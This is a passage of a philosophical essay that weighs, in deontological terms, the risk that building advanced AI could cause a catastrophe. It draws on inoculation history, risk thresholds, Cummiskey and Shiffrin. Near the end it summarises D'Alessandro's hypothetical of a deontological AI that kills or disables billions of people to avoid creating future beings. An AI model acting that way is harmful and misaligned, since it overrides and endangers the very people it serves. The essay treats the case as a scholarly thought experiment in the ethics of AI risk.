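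The inoculator and the AI developer are most alike in that each creates a danger he could have left alone, so neither can compare himself to Kant's sailor. But the inoculator replaces a natural disease with a milder form of it, while the developer adds a new danger to the diseases people already have, in the hope of removing some of them later. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery is meant to answer this objection, since all of us will die without some great advance in medicine. The comparison presents AI the way Eriksen describes inoculation, as a safer way through something unavoidable, but this defence works only if building AI really is the safer way.

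In the passage about the sailor, only the person who decides is exposed to the risk. The drafts add children and other people. In practice neighbours were in danger too, because an inoculated person had real smallpox and could pass it on. *War Against Smallpox*, a history of Jenner's vaccine, mentions the risk to public health when inoculation became popular in towns. The danger to others is the part of inoculation that most resembles advanced AI, since a neighbour could die because somebody else took a precaution. Keeping patients away from everyone else was a partial remedy. *Fire with Fire*, a history of inoculation, describes an eight-year-old orphan who was inoculated with his schoolmates and then shut up with other patients in an "inoculation stable". Developers can also try to confine an AI system while they test it, but a system's actions may reach well beyond the company that runs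 it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Adults could usually refuse inoculation for themselves, but children depended on their parents to refuse for them. *What Do You Think of Smallpox Inoculation?* (Albrecht, 1998) quotes a German gazette of 1768, which held that nobody should blame parents for either choice, because a child might die either way. It concluded that the father must decide alone. This gave one man a lot of power over a child, but at least he knew her and would have to live with the result. With AI, parents cannot opt their children out of the risk of a catastrophe.

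Today's medical trials depend even more heavily on the right to refuse. Borges argues that Kant's ethics allows healthy people to volunteer to be deliberately infected in a vaccine trial as one way of helping others, provided they know what they are agreeing to and the researchers keep the risk of death remote. She denies that beneficence can require anyone to risk their life. On her view, a company could test an AI-designed drug on willing patients. The same reasoning wouldn't let it expose the whole world to a risk of death, because most people haven't agreed to take that risk.

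People also knew the odds of inoculation far better than anyone knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. In one small town described in *Fire with Fire*, the parish hired a surgeon to inoculate the poor. He treated 336 people over a couple of weeks, and two of them died. That is one death in 168, well within the range Hervé gives, and the next parish could take it into account. Estimates of the risk still varied eightfold, but they were based on actual deaths. Bostrom and Jones had to assume their figures for the risk from AI, because nobody can launch superintelligence many times and count how often it ends in catastrophe. A parish could also stop inoculating if too many patients died in the first week.

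Finally, nearly everyone who accepted inoculation stood to gain from it personally, so a doctor could justify it to each patient by that patient's own chances, without mentioning the good of society. Advanced AI would offer a similar balance of risk and benefit to the very sick, but a much worse one to people with many healthy years ahead of them. Exposing a healthy child to the risk now would be like inoculating a boy on a remote island that smallpox had never reached. He might need protection if he ever sailed to the mainland, but until then he would do better to wait, since a much safer method might appear, as Jenner's vaccine did a few years after Kant asked his question.

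## How a strict duty applies when the harm is only a risk

Opponents of advanced AI have to explain how a strict duty applies to someone who only might be breaching it. A man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it knows that he is deceiving the lender, and a householder who sends a murderer next door knows that a stranger is asleep there. But an AI developer doesn't know that a new system will kill anybody, and it may well not.

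### Any chance or only certainty

Suppose a duty outranks every benefit, and an act has some probability of breaching it. Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, finds three positions that a defender of the duty could take:

- Any probability above zero rules the act out.
- Only a probability of 100% rules it out.
- A probability above some threshold in between rules it out.

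If a strict duty forbids any risk of harm, however small, it forbids almost everything people do. Someone who drives a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian, and a surgeon might kill a patient with the anaesthetic. Huemer adds that almost anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten. But if the duty applies only when the harm is certain, it hardly ever applies. A developer would then be allowed to launch a system with a 99% chance of killing everyone if the benefit were large enough.

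In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nicholas Decker argues that deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, can hardly oppose AGI "without hypocrisy" because they impose risks on others every day. They drive to work although they might run somebody over, and talk to people although they might give them the flu. Even playing outside, he says, could give someone a disease that wipes out humanity. He adds that once deontologists start arguing about which numbers to believe, they have given in to consequentialism, the view that only results matter.

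Decker is right that putting other people at risk isn't always wrong. But someone can consider how likely harm is without thinking that results alone determine what is right. For example, drunk-driving law sets a blood alcohol limit, and a driver who is over it can't excuse himself by citing the good he would have done once he got home.

### The threshold and the two skiers

One possible compromise is to set a threshold. For example, a deontologist might say that nobody may do anything with more than a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person, but that below this level the benefits can justify the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports the common complaint that any such figure is arbitrary. It's hard to see why the limit should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%.

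Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a probability threshold. He imagines that he has tickets to a big game but may have promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend paint her house. He ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as keeping a promise, enjoying the game when he had made no promise, painting when he had made no promise, and breaking a promise. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of this ranking, and more likely to reach some levels, so he has no reason to choose the game. If the chance is lower, the game is more likely to give him one of the two best outcomes, and the argument no longer rules it out.

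Tarsney presents 50% only as a minimum standard of caution. He thinks a judge plainly shouldn't ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. His argument is little help with AI, because hardly anyone believes developers may take a 49% chance of killing everyone.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a more serious problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You believe that you should kill a skier who is trying to murder people, but that you must never kill one who endangers them innocently. You can't tell which kind either skier is.

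Say the threshold is a 10% risk of killing an innocent person, and each of two skiers has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either one alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, so it seems you may not shoot both. You might reply that each shot is a separate act, but Jackson and Smith ask you to imagine killing both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single act with a risk above the threshold, and it's hard to believe you may kill them with two bullets but not with one.

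Huemer thinks thresholds conflict with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If I may do one thing whether or not I do another, and the other whether or not I do the first, then I may do both. (The "whether or not" matters. If cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, I may not cut the red wire once I have cut the blue one.)

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the threshold should apply separately to the risk each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 6% chance of dying innocently, but nobody faces the 11.6% chance, so you may shoot both. Their reply also helps explain why a country may have criminal courts, even though courts will almost certainly convict some innocent people over the years. Any particular innocent person has only a small chance of being convicted.

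But counting person by person has some terrible implications. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war in two ways. Suppose the threshold is a 10% risk to any one person. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk, so the soldier would have to choose the missile.

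In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), Sergio Tenenbaum imagines that driving to a shop would release a virus almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk would be only one in seven billion, but nobody may drive there to buy running shoes when someone will almost certainly die as a result.

With AI, it makes little difference whether we measure the risk to each person or the risk that anyone is harmed. If a system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody, each person has a 1% chance of being killed by it, and the chance that it kills anyone is also 1%.

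### Ten training runs

Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a company plans ten training runs, each with an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Each run on its own is below the threshold. The chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The combined risk from the first two runs is just below 1%, and the third raises it to about 1.5%. The reply from Aboodi and his colleagues doesn't help the company, because a farmer who has never touched a computer faces the whole 4.9% risk himself. Huemer had already noticed that their solution fails when several risks fall on one person. He granted that such cases are less common, but they would be normal with catastrophic AI.

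The runs might not be independent. If they shared a hidden flaw that would cause a catastrophe either in all ten or in none, the total risk would be only 0.5%. The most it could be is 5%. But a company can't assume that its risks overlap just because that would make the total smaller.

Tenenbaum explains why the company has to consider all ten runs together. He imagines taking his dog to work in a large office building where one colleague, he doesn't know who, is allergic to dogs. She would have a reaction only if she got stuck in a lift with the dog for a long time. He may bring the dog, because this is so unlikely, and if she did have a reaction he could honestly call it a tragic coincidence. Then he becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but if his colleague had a reaction now, she could tell him that it was likely to happen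 sooner or later.

He concludes that following a policy is itself an act, and that it can be wrong even if each step would be permissible alone. He therefore accepts the result that Jackson and Smith found absurd, but the lift example makes it look sensible. A company whose business is training ever more powerful systems is in the lift operator's position, and it can't escape the problem by dividing one dangerous training run into ten stages.

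If ten different firms carry out one run each, it is less clear who should add up the risks. The farmer still faces a 4.9% risk, but no firm has exposed him to more than 0.5%.

Huemer discusses a similar question about juries. If each jury had to count the risks of convicting an innocent person that all other juries had taken, the standard of proof would rise with every trial until nobody could be convicted. If each jury counted only the risks it had taken itself, two juries with the same evidence might have to reach different verdicts because one had already taken a risk in an earlier trial. Tarsney also finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, just because the second person has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

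AI firms would face the same problem. If each firm had to count everyone's runs, the two fastest could go ahead and the other eight would have to stop, which would encourage all of them to rush. If each counted only its own, the total risk would have no limit, and a firm could evade the threshold by splitting itself into ten subsidiaries.

Tarsney sees no reasonable way to deny that if one person may take a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten people, a thousand people may each do so separately, even though at least one innocent person would then almost certainly die. But in his example, each of the thousand endangers a different person. If a thousand firms each took an independent 1% risk of killing everyone, they would all endanger the same people, and the chance of catastrophe would be over 99.99%. Even if one firm's risk were acceptable, that would not justify the combined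 risk.

Governments are better placed than firms to add up the risks. A firm may not know how dangerous its rivals' runs are, and it can't stop them. A government can make firms report their estimates, set a limit on the total risk and divide that limit among them. If it lets all ten runs go ahead, it is responsible for a policy with a 4.9% risk, just as the lift operator is responsible for all his rides. Kant's view that a state may use coercion to prevent injury supports giving governments this task. They would have to cooperate if the firms were in different countries.

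The firms would still have some responsibility even if governments did nothing. Suppose a company releases poison into a river in an amount that would be harmless by itself. If it knows that nine other companies are doing the same and that the total will kill people downstream, the small size of its share doesn't excuse it.

### Multiplying the duty by the odds

Huemer prefers to give each duty a finite weight W, rather than a threshold, and multiply it by the probability p that the act breaches the duty. A 0.5% chance of a breach would count against an act by 0.005 × W, and further risks would add to this, so there would be no sudden change from permitted to forbidden. But if W is finite, a large enough benefit can always outweigh it. The Kantian objection to building AI would then count against building it in a calculation like Bostrom's, and the developer could go ahead if the expected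 benefits were large enough.

Other philosophers also multiply the harm by its probability, but they cap the value of the benefits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an innocent person counts as −1000, and saving lives counts for at most 100, however many are saved. An action certain to kill an innocent person is then always forbidden, but one with up to a 10% risk of doing so is allowed if it saves enough people. This is another answer to Decker, because it combines an absolute prohibition with arithmetic. Seth Lazar also fits duties into decision theory, and in *In dubious battle* he rejects a threshold modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt.

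Developers can get little guidance from a ceiling until somebody decides how much the number of victims matters. If each of eight billion deaths counted as −1000, the largest acceptable risk of killing everyone would be about one in 80 billion. The largest acceptable risk would rise to 10% if killing everyone counted as −1000 in total, the same as killing one person.

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists shouldn't multiply the seriousness of a wrong by its probability at all. Multiplying by probability makes sense for an investor, who wants as much money as possible, but people who refuse to lie aren't trying to produce as much honesty as possible. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that taking a 5% chance of telling a lie is 5% as disrespectful as lying.

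He gives the example of promising his wife to do something and then forgetting what it was. He is a little more likely to have promised to buy yogurt than anything else, but that is still not very likely. He denies that he must buy yogurt just because doing so gives him the best chance of keeping his promise. He should try to find out what he promised, and if he can't, he may owe his wife an apology.

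Tenenbaum thinks that killing people, seriously endangering them and failing to guarantee their complete safety are different kinds of act, with vague boundaries between them. He suggests that people may impose trivial risks for small benefits but may endanger someone's life only for a very significant good. Which kind of act it is depends only partly on the odds. Tenenbaum says he drives badly and shoots even worse, so he might be more likely to kill a man by giving him a lift than by firing a few shots at him from ten metres away, yet only the shooting would count as endangering him.

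This is a better reply to Decker than any particular threshold, because it explains why two acts with the same odds may differ morally. But it doesn't show that building AI is wrong. Tenenbaum accepts that a high-speed chase might be justified to stop a murderer, even though it endangers other drivers. Supporters of AI could likewise say that curing most diseases might justify the risk of building it.

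In another of his examples, a driver is taking food to a town where people are starving. The food may come too late unless he takes a shortcut across farmland where children often play and where he couldn't see them from his truck. Tenenbaum thinks the driver must not cross. But in harvest season, when a strict rule keeps the children away, the driver should take the shortcut even though he can't be certain nobody is there. So the prospect of saving lives can justify a remote danger to others but not a serious one.

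### Fair exchange, precautions and refusal

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson judges a risk by the whole practice that creates it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Driving comes fairly close. I endanger your children when I drive past your house, and you endanger mine, but we can both get to work and an ambulance can reach us in an emergency. This exchange also depends on precautions such as driving tests and speed limits. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still treated other people's safety with contempt.

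People can also refuse some of the risks of traffic. They can stay away from busy roads, and a town can close its centre to cars. But nobody can avoid traffic completely, so the right to refuse can't mean that each person has a veto over every risk.

The odds still matter under Hansson's test, because whether a practice works to a person's advantage depends partly on how likely it is to kill her. A developer who had taken every known precaution and still faced a 10% chance of killing everyone couldn't justify the launch by citing those precautions.

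The answer also depends on when we ask whether the person at risk gains. Contractualists, who think that right acts follow rules nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about when to ask. A rule that permits driving benefits nearly everybody if we judge it before anyone sets out, but once a few people have died so that many others could save time, it is hard to justify to those who died.

AI looks worse than driving whether we judge it before or after the outcome is known. Before a launch, the risk already outweighs the expected benefit for many healthy people. After a catastrophe, there would be no large group of people who had benefited while a few had died. The table compares the two practices.

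| | Driving | Advanced AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair exchange | Most people both impose the risk and benefit from the roads | A few developers impose the risk on everyone, and some people may benefit much more than others | Degree |
| Precautions | A long record of accidents shows what works | Nobody can learn from repeated catastrophes | Degree for smaller failures, kind for a catastrophe |
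| Chance to refuse | People can avoid some traffic and vote for stricter rules | Individuals cannot avoid the risk, though governments could refuse it for them | Degree |
| Correction afterwards | Survivors can compensate families and change the rules | There may be no survivors | Kind |

The differences of degree between driving and AI could shrink. A child who lives beside a motorway gets little in return for the risks of driving, and people would get more in return for the risks of AI if everybody had a right to share in the gains. Developers could also find better ways to test their systems, and governments could let the public decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

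But road deaths and human extinction differ in kind because of what can happen afterwards. When too many people die on a road, the survivors can lower the speed limit. Extinction would end the system that was supposed to make the exchange of risks fair, so no later generation could make up for an unfair bargain.

This doesn't rule out every act that has some chance of causing extinction. Decker's example of catching a disease while playing outside has the same worst outcome as an AI catastrophe, but the risk is extremely small, everybody imposes it on everybody else, and avoiding it would mean giving up ordinary human contact. But if someone knew she was carrying a deadly plague, most of us would expect her to stay at home.

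A deontologist can therefore accept ordinary contact and oppose a dangerous AI system without hypocrisy, but she must apply the same standard to other risks. If she objects to AI because it might kill people who never agreed to the danger, she should also object to an experiment that creates an equally dangerous virus.

### At what risk the duty applies

None of these arguments gives an exact figure, and it would be surprising if one did. Tenenbaum imagines firing at an attacker while a bystander runs towards the line of fire. If the shot would be wrong because it seriously endangered her, moving the gun by a millimetre wouldn't make it right. Similarly, the difference between a 0.99% and a 1.01% risk doesn't seem enough to decide whether a developer may build an AI system.

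At a risk of several percent, the duty clearly applies. If the risk is 5%, the developer exposes each person to the same chance of death as someone who fires a revolver at her with one bullet in its twenty chambers. Good intentions and careful work don't change that. Nor does it matter whether the 5% comes from one training run or from a whole series. (Whether saving an enormous number of lives could override the duty is a separate question.)

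If the total risk is as remote as the dangers people routinely accept from one another, perhaps one in many millions, the strict duty plausibly doesn't apply. Developers should still take reasonable precautions. Amodei's admission that the risk from AI will never be precisely zero doesn't by itself show that he is doing anything wrong.

Between these levels, the case for permitting the risk is stronger if outsiders can check the estimates, someone counts all firms' runs together, the people at risk share in the benefits, and the public has a real chance to refuse. Without these conditions, even a single run with a 0.5% risk plausibly breaches the duty. Such a run exposes everyone to a one-in-200 chance of death, which is within the range of death risks from smallpox inoculation. Kant hesitated over inoculation even for people who chose it to protect themselves.

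Often nobody will know which of these levels a system falls into. Tenenbaum thinks that a host who suspects his guest is a vegetarian should find out before he cooks, and that having avoided asking would be no excuse. He also imagines a man who charges children to pet his llama. The man knows that the llama doesn't spit. Then he hears that one girl is so allergic to llama saliva that being spat on would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. His evidence about the llama hasn't changed, but he can no longer claim to know that she is safe.

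Developers likewise need much better evidence of safety for a system that could kill everyone than for one that might give a wrong answer about train times. If they can't tell whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred million or one in twenty, they can't claim that the risk they're imposing is trivial. They may continue research if they can show that the research itself carries only a remote risk, but they shouldn't build the system until they know more.

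## Whether enough lives can override the strict duty

Someone can accept a strict duty not to endanger people without their agreement and still think that saving enough lives would justify breaking it. David Cummiskey argues that Kant's principle of respect for persons requires us to save as many people as we can, even if that means sacrificing a few. Threshold deontologists think that a strict duty applies unless the consequences of keeping it would be bad enough to pass some very high threshold.

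### Cummiskey's argument for sacrificing some to save more

Cummiskey set out his argument in an article in 1990 and in the book *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996). He doesn't claim that Kant was a consequentialist. He thinks Kant's premises lead to consequentialism whether or not Kant noticed. Gluchman (2018), in *Kant and Consequentialism*, follows the argument through the book, and its main steps are roughly these:

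1. Rational beings are the source of all other value, so they have unconditional value themselves.
2. If I must think of myself in this way, I must think of every other rational being in the same way, and count them all equally.
3. Anyone who values rational beings unconditionally must promote what they need in order to live and act freely, and must put this ahead of making people happy.
4. When we can't protect everyone, counting people equally means saving more of them rather than fewer.
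5. So we may sometimes sacrifice some people to save more.

In Cummiskey's example, attacks on a city would help end a long war, but they would kill children, old people and foreigners who oppose the war. If the attacks would save many more lives, he doesn't see why a Kantian must refuse to carry them out.

A Kantian would answer that the attackers use the people in the city merely as means. Cummiskey replies that the formula of humanity forbids using people for subjective goals, which depend on what somebody wants. In his view, saving lives is an objective goal, which everyone has reason to pursue regardless of what they want.

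This reply permits too much. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient and gives the patient's organs to five dying people also has an objective goal. Cummiskey accepts that his theory could in principle require sacrificing an innocent person, though not in practice.

Cummiskey is more persuasive when he puts the burden of proof on his opponents. Kant thought that strict duties limit the duty to promote other people's happiness, but Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, objects that Kantians must show this, not assume it. Christine Korsgaard tries to avoid the burden by denying that the point of an action is always to produce something. In her view, if no good reason could ever support a certain kind of act, the act is wrong, however useful it would be. Cummiskey answers that this leaves open which reasons are good ones. He also sees no contradiction in willing that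 everybody promote the good, since more good would come of it.

### Whether dignity can be added up

Kant writes in the *Groundwork* that a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas a being with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent (4:434). A shopkeeper who breaks my cup can give me another, but one who kills my brother can't make up for it by saving two strangers. Thomas Hill takes passages like this to rule out the addition in Cummiskey's fourth step, because dignity isn't a quantity, so five people don't have more of it than one person does.

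Taken too far, this reply would stop numbers from mattering at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* considers the view that we can't add up wrongs to different people, because nobody suffers the total. The same reasoning would apply to harms, so five deaths would be no worse than one. We would then have no reason to turn a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, or to avoid turning it from one towards five. Few deontologists accept this, and opponents of advanced AI have a particular reason to reject it, since their case rests partly on the number of people a catastrophe would kill.

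It is more plausible that the number of people we can save matters when we choose whom to rescue but doesn't by itself make it permissible to kill. A lifeboat captain who can't reach everyone should head for a group of five rather than a lone swimmer, but it doesn't follow that she may run over the lone swimmer to reach the five in time.

Richard Dean defends this difference by distinguishing respecting an end from producing more of it. Most ends are states of affairs that we try to bring about, such as a visit to Egypt. Dean argues in *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself* that rational nature isn't mainly an end of this kind. If it were, we might have to have as many children as possible. Its special status lies in how we must treat the people who have it. In an earlier article, *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism* (2000), Dean traces Cummiskey's mistake to the idea that things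 have value before anyone rationally chooses them, whereas Kant believed that things have value because a rational agent would choose them.

The point about children doesn't refute Cummiskey, who wants to maximize the conditions that rational beings need, not the number of rational beings, as Dean acknowledges. Dean's reading mainly forbids destroying people for the sake of one's *desires*, so it's unclear what to do when other people's lives are at stake. Dean therefore gives good reason to think that Cummiskey's conclusion doesn't follow from Kant's premises, but the conclusion might still be true.

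Frances Kamm gives a more direct argument against it. Suppose morality allowed us to kill one person whenever this would save five. Fewer people might die, but everyone, including the five, would be the sort of being that others may kill to save a larger number. Kamm thinks the prohibition gives all of us a higher status, even those who die because of it. Shelly Kagan replied that permission to kill would give us a different status, as beings whom others may do more to save. It isn't obvious why the first status matters more, and a dying patient might well prefer the second. Still, nearly everyone sides with Kamm in the case of the surgeon.

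Even a consequentialist doesn't have to follow Cummiskey. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* combines consequentialism with a Kantian theory of value and lets the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting. On this view, a person may be forbidden to commit a wrong even to prevent two other people from committing similar ones. If a company's duty concerns its own actions, then a rival's greater recklessness isn't enough to excuse the company for building a dangerous system first.

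### Counting the lives at stake in AI

Even if Cummiskey were right, his principle would support building advanced AI only if building it saved more lives than it took. Bostrom uses a figure of about 62 million deaths a year. Suppose a successful launch would stop all these deaths at once, and a failed launch would kill all eight billion people alive. During a year's delay, 62 million people would die, or about 0.8% of eight billion. So waiting saves more lives on average if another year of safety research would reduce the risk of a failed launch by more than 0.8 percentage points.

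This is the same trade-off as in Bostrom's model of delay, except that it counts deaths instead of years of life. If the risk of killing everybody falls by a tenth each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once that risk is about 8%. Anyone who decides by counting deaths would then have to launch despite the remaining risk.

That result is hard to accept, and it depends on a very optimistic assumption about cures. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths in its first years, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths, and the launch would have to wait until the risk fell to about 0.8%.

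The count also excludes abundance, because Cummiskey ranks people's lives and freedom above their happiness and rejects sacrificing anyone's life or freedom for a net gain in happiness. A developer who relied on his theory could cite lives saved, but not higher incomes.

### Moore's threshold

Kant endorsed the saying *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "let justice be done, though the world perish". Absolutists take this literally and think a strict duty holds whatever happens. The saying fits AI oddly, because the world might perish if developers break the duty rather than keep it.

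Absolutism seems least plausible when a small wrong would prevent a huge disaster. The philosopher of law Michael Moore rejected it in *Torture and the Balance of Evils*, a 1989 article on an Israeli commission's report about the interrogation of terrorist suspects. He thinks nobody may torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so can become permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if enough lives are at risk. He can't believe we ought to allow a nuclear war rather than torture one innocent person. But he sets the threshold very high and thinks almost none of the decisions interrogators actually face would reach it.

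In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If a thousand lives can justify torture, why not 900? *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes this as a worry about "alien additions" that save the theory from counterexamples but don't fit the rest of it.

As with thresholds for risk, explaining why there should be a threshold at all is a deeper problem than the lack of an exact figure. If an innocent person's claim against torture defeats the claims of 900 people, it is strange that adding another hundred people should change that, since none of the thousand has a stronger claim than any of the 900 had. Moore could say that the innocent person's claim always had a large but limited weight. But then he would be weighing the wrong against its results in every case, and his view would be much closer to consequentialism than it first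 appears.

Alexander also argues that a threshold has perverse results when the number of people in danger is just below it. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives, and 999 people are in danger. Nobody may torture an innocent person to save them. But someone could make torture permissible by putting one more person in danger, and the torture could then save all thousand.

An AI developer could do something similar without pushing anyone. If he may build advanced AI when enough people can be saved no other way, he could strengthen his case by hiring researchers away from safer medical work, because fewer people would then be looking for other cures.

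### Applying a threshold to AI

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a simple threshold from one on a sliding scale. A simple threshold is the same for every duty. Once the consequences are bad enough to reach it, the strict duty loses priority and we compare outcomes. If the threshold were a million deaths, ordinary deaths would exceed it within a week, and we would again be counting lives with an 8% risk of killing everyone.

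This version also has ugly results outside AI. Suppose that infecting ten unwilling people would bring forward a vaccine by two years, against a disease that kills 600,000 people a year. That would save 1.2 million lives, more than the threshold, so this version would permit scientists to infect them by force. Most of us would still condemn the experiment. Deaths from disease never stop, so they will pass any fixed number if we count for long enough. A defender of thresholds therefore has to set the number far higher or explain why a sudden emergency is different from deaths that add up steadily over time.

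On a sliding scale, the worse the wrong, the more it takes to justify it. One way to model this is to require that a certain number of people, k, be saved for each person killed. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and N the number of people alive. On average, the launch kills p · N people. It saves at most (1 − p) · N. It passes the test only if

(1 − p) · N ≥ k · p · N

which simplifies to

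p ≤ 1 / (k + 1)

The size of the population cancels out, because the billions of people who would benefit are the same billions who would be in danger. A developer therefore can't justify a higher risk by pointing out how many people would benefit. If k is 1,000, the highest acceptable risk is about 0.1%, and if k is 100, it is about 1%. Both figures assume that AI would save everyone and that no one would be saved without it. If AI saved only one person in ten, the acceptable risks would be about a tenth as large.

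Tenenbaum would object to multiplying a wrong by its probability in this way, and nobody knows the right value of k. Still, the model shows why catastrophic AI differs from the cases for which philosophers designed thresholds. When an interrogator tortures one person to save a city, the victim is not one of the beneficiaries, and there can be far more beneficiaries than victims. A launch that might kill everyone can't have more beneficiaries than potential victims unless we count people who don't exist yet, and extinction would prevent them from ever existing.

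The interrogator also needs good evidence. In the stock example, someone has hidden a nuclear bomb, and torturing an innocent person is the only way to save the people nearby. If there may be no bomb, or if the police could evacuate the city, the interrogator can't claim that the threshold permits torture.

A developer would likewise need good evidence that the system would produce cures, and that the chance of catastrophe is low enough. He could count only the deaths that a delay would add, which excludes people who would die before any treatment reached them and people whom ordinary medicine would save in time. He must also show that safer research couldn't prevent most of the same deaths, which is hard to do while safer research keeps finding treatments.

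Supporters of AI might satisfy these conditions in an emergency. If a new virus were about to kill half of humanity, and only a system with a 0.01% chance of catastrophe could stop it, a threshold deontologist should probably let them use it. Heart disease and cancer kill enormous numbers of people, but there are other ways to fight them.

### Gold from the sky

Moore's threshold depends on both the kind and the amount of good at stake. As Alexander explains the view, consequences are more likely to override a duty if breaking it averts something horrible than if it only makes people quite well off. Seana Shiffrin's paper *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) helps explain why.

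Shiffrin imagines a rich man who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island. They are already comfortable, and he can't visit them or ask whether they want the money. He flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, trying not to hit anyone. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and agrees that he is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man still wronged him and owes him an apology and compensation.

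She compares this with a rescuer who finds an unconscious man and can save his life only by breaking his arm. The rescuer does nothing wrong, although he doesn't have the man's consent either. The difference is that the rescuer prevents a greater harm, while the gold is what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, a good that neither removes nor prevents harm. She concludes that we may sometimes harm a person without their consent to spare them something worse, but not to give them a pure benefit.

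This may not hold for slight harms. If the gold had only bruised the man's toe, most people would find it hard to be indignant for him. But the case is convincing for serious injuries, and a risk of killing everyone is much more serious than a broken arm.

Curing a disease such as motor neurone disease relieves a harm, so it resembles the rescue in Shiffrin's example rather than the gold. But the rescuer breaks the arm of the man he saves, and the example doesn't justify breaking a bystander's arm. A launch would endanger many healthy people for the sake of the sick. So cures are the right kind of good to weigh against a harm, but a developer still has to justify imposing the harm on somebody else.

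Treatments for ageing are harder to classify. Curing an 80-year-old's dementia plainly removes a harm. It's much less clear whether giving a healthy 900-year-old another century prevents a harm (death) or adds a benefit to a life that was already very full. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years includes both kinds of good.

Abundance includes both kinds too. For a family that can't afford food, a higher income prevents hunger and illness. For people who already live comfortably, extra income is like the gold. A developer could count the relief of poverty in favour of advanced AI, provided that the poor would receive the money. But the world already has enough wealth to relieve much poverty without new AI systems, so he would struggle to show that he had no alternative.

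The happiness of future AI systems would be an even purer benefit. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that some utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs, though it offers little evidence that anyone in charge would do so. Anyone who did couldn't claim to be rescuing those AIs, since beings that don't exist yet suffer no harm.

### When the asymmetry goes too far

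Opponents of AI might want a stronger principle, on which even very large benefits almost never justify harm. William D'Alessandro shows where that could lead. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) considers what would happen if engineers gave a powerful AI system a deontological morality. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. D'Alessandro derives antinatalism from this, the view that it is wrong to have children:

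1. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Helping to cause pain is a way of harming, and helping to cause pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of life to a child aren't dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

The best-known antinatalist, David Benatar, reaches this conclusion from the claim that most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro's version needs only the weaker claim that the good in a typical life doesn't hugely outweigh the bad. Shiffrin's distinction also counts against having children, since parents impose the hardships of life on a child who can't consent and who would have suffered nothing if they hadn't conceived her. But Shiffrin doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong.

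This is a problem for anyone who opposes AI because it might end humanity. Benatar accepts that it would be better if humans became extinct, and sooner rather than later. He could still object to an AI system that killed people, but he couldn't count the loss of all later generations as part of the harm.

An AI system that held such views might be dangerous. D'Alessandro imagines one that expects people to use it to create perhaps 10²³ new beings. If it wanted to minimize its own future wrongs, it might kill or disable the ten billion people who could make it create them. He doesn't think every deontological system would behave like this. One that cared only about its present acts might just refuse to help.

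Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill derive an even stranger result, which D'Alessandro also discusses. If you drive to the shops, you slightly delay other people, and some of them will conceive children at a different moment. Different children will be born, and you will have helped to cause everything they and their descendants suffer and do. You will have helped to cause their joys too, but on a strong asymmetry these count for much less. If you stay at home, you only *allow* whatever suffering happens anyway. It seems to follow that you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life.

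To avoid this result, D'Alessandro favours a proposal by Charlotte Unruh. She holds that causing harm is worse than allowing it only if the act increases somebody's risk of harm, judged in advance. Your trip to the shops changes who will be born, but it doesn't foreseeably increase any particular person's risk. The proposal may also help against antinatalism, because a child who would otherwise never exist has no earlier level of risk for her parents to increase. Benatar would probably answer that creating her exposes her to every risk she will ever face.

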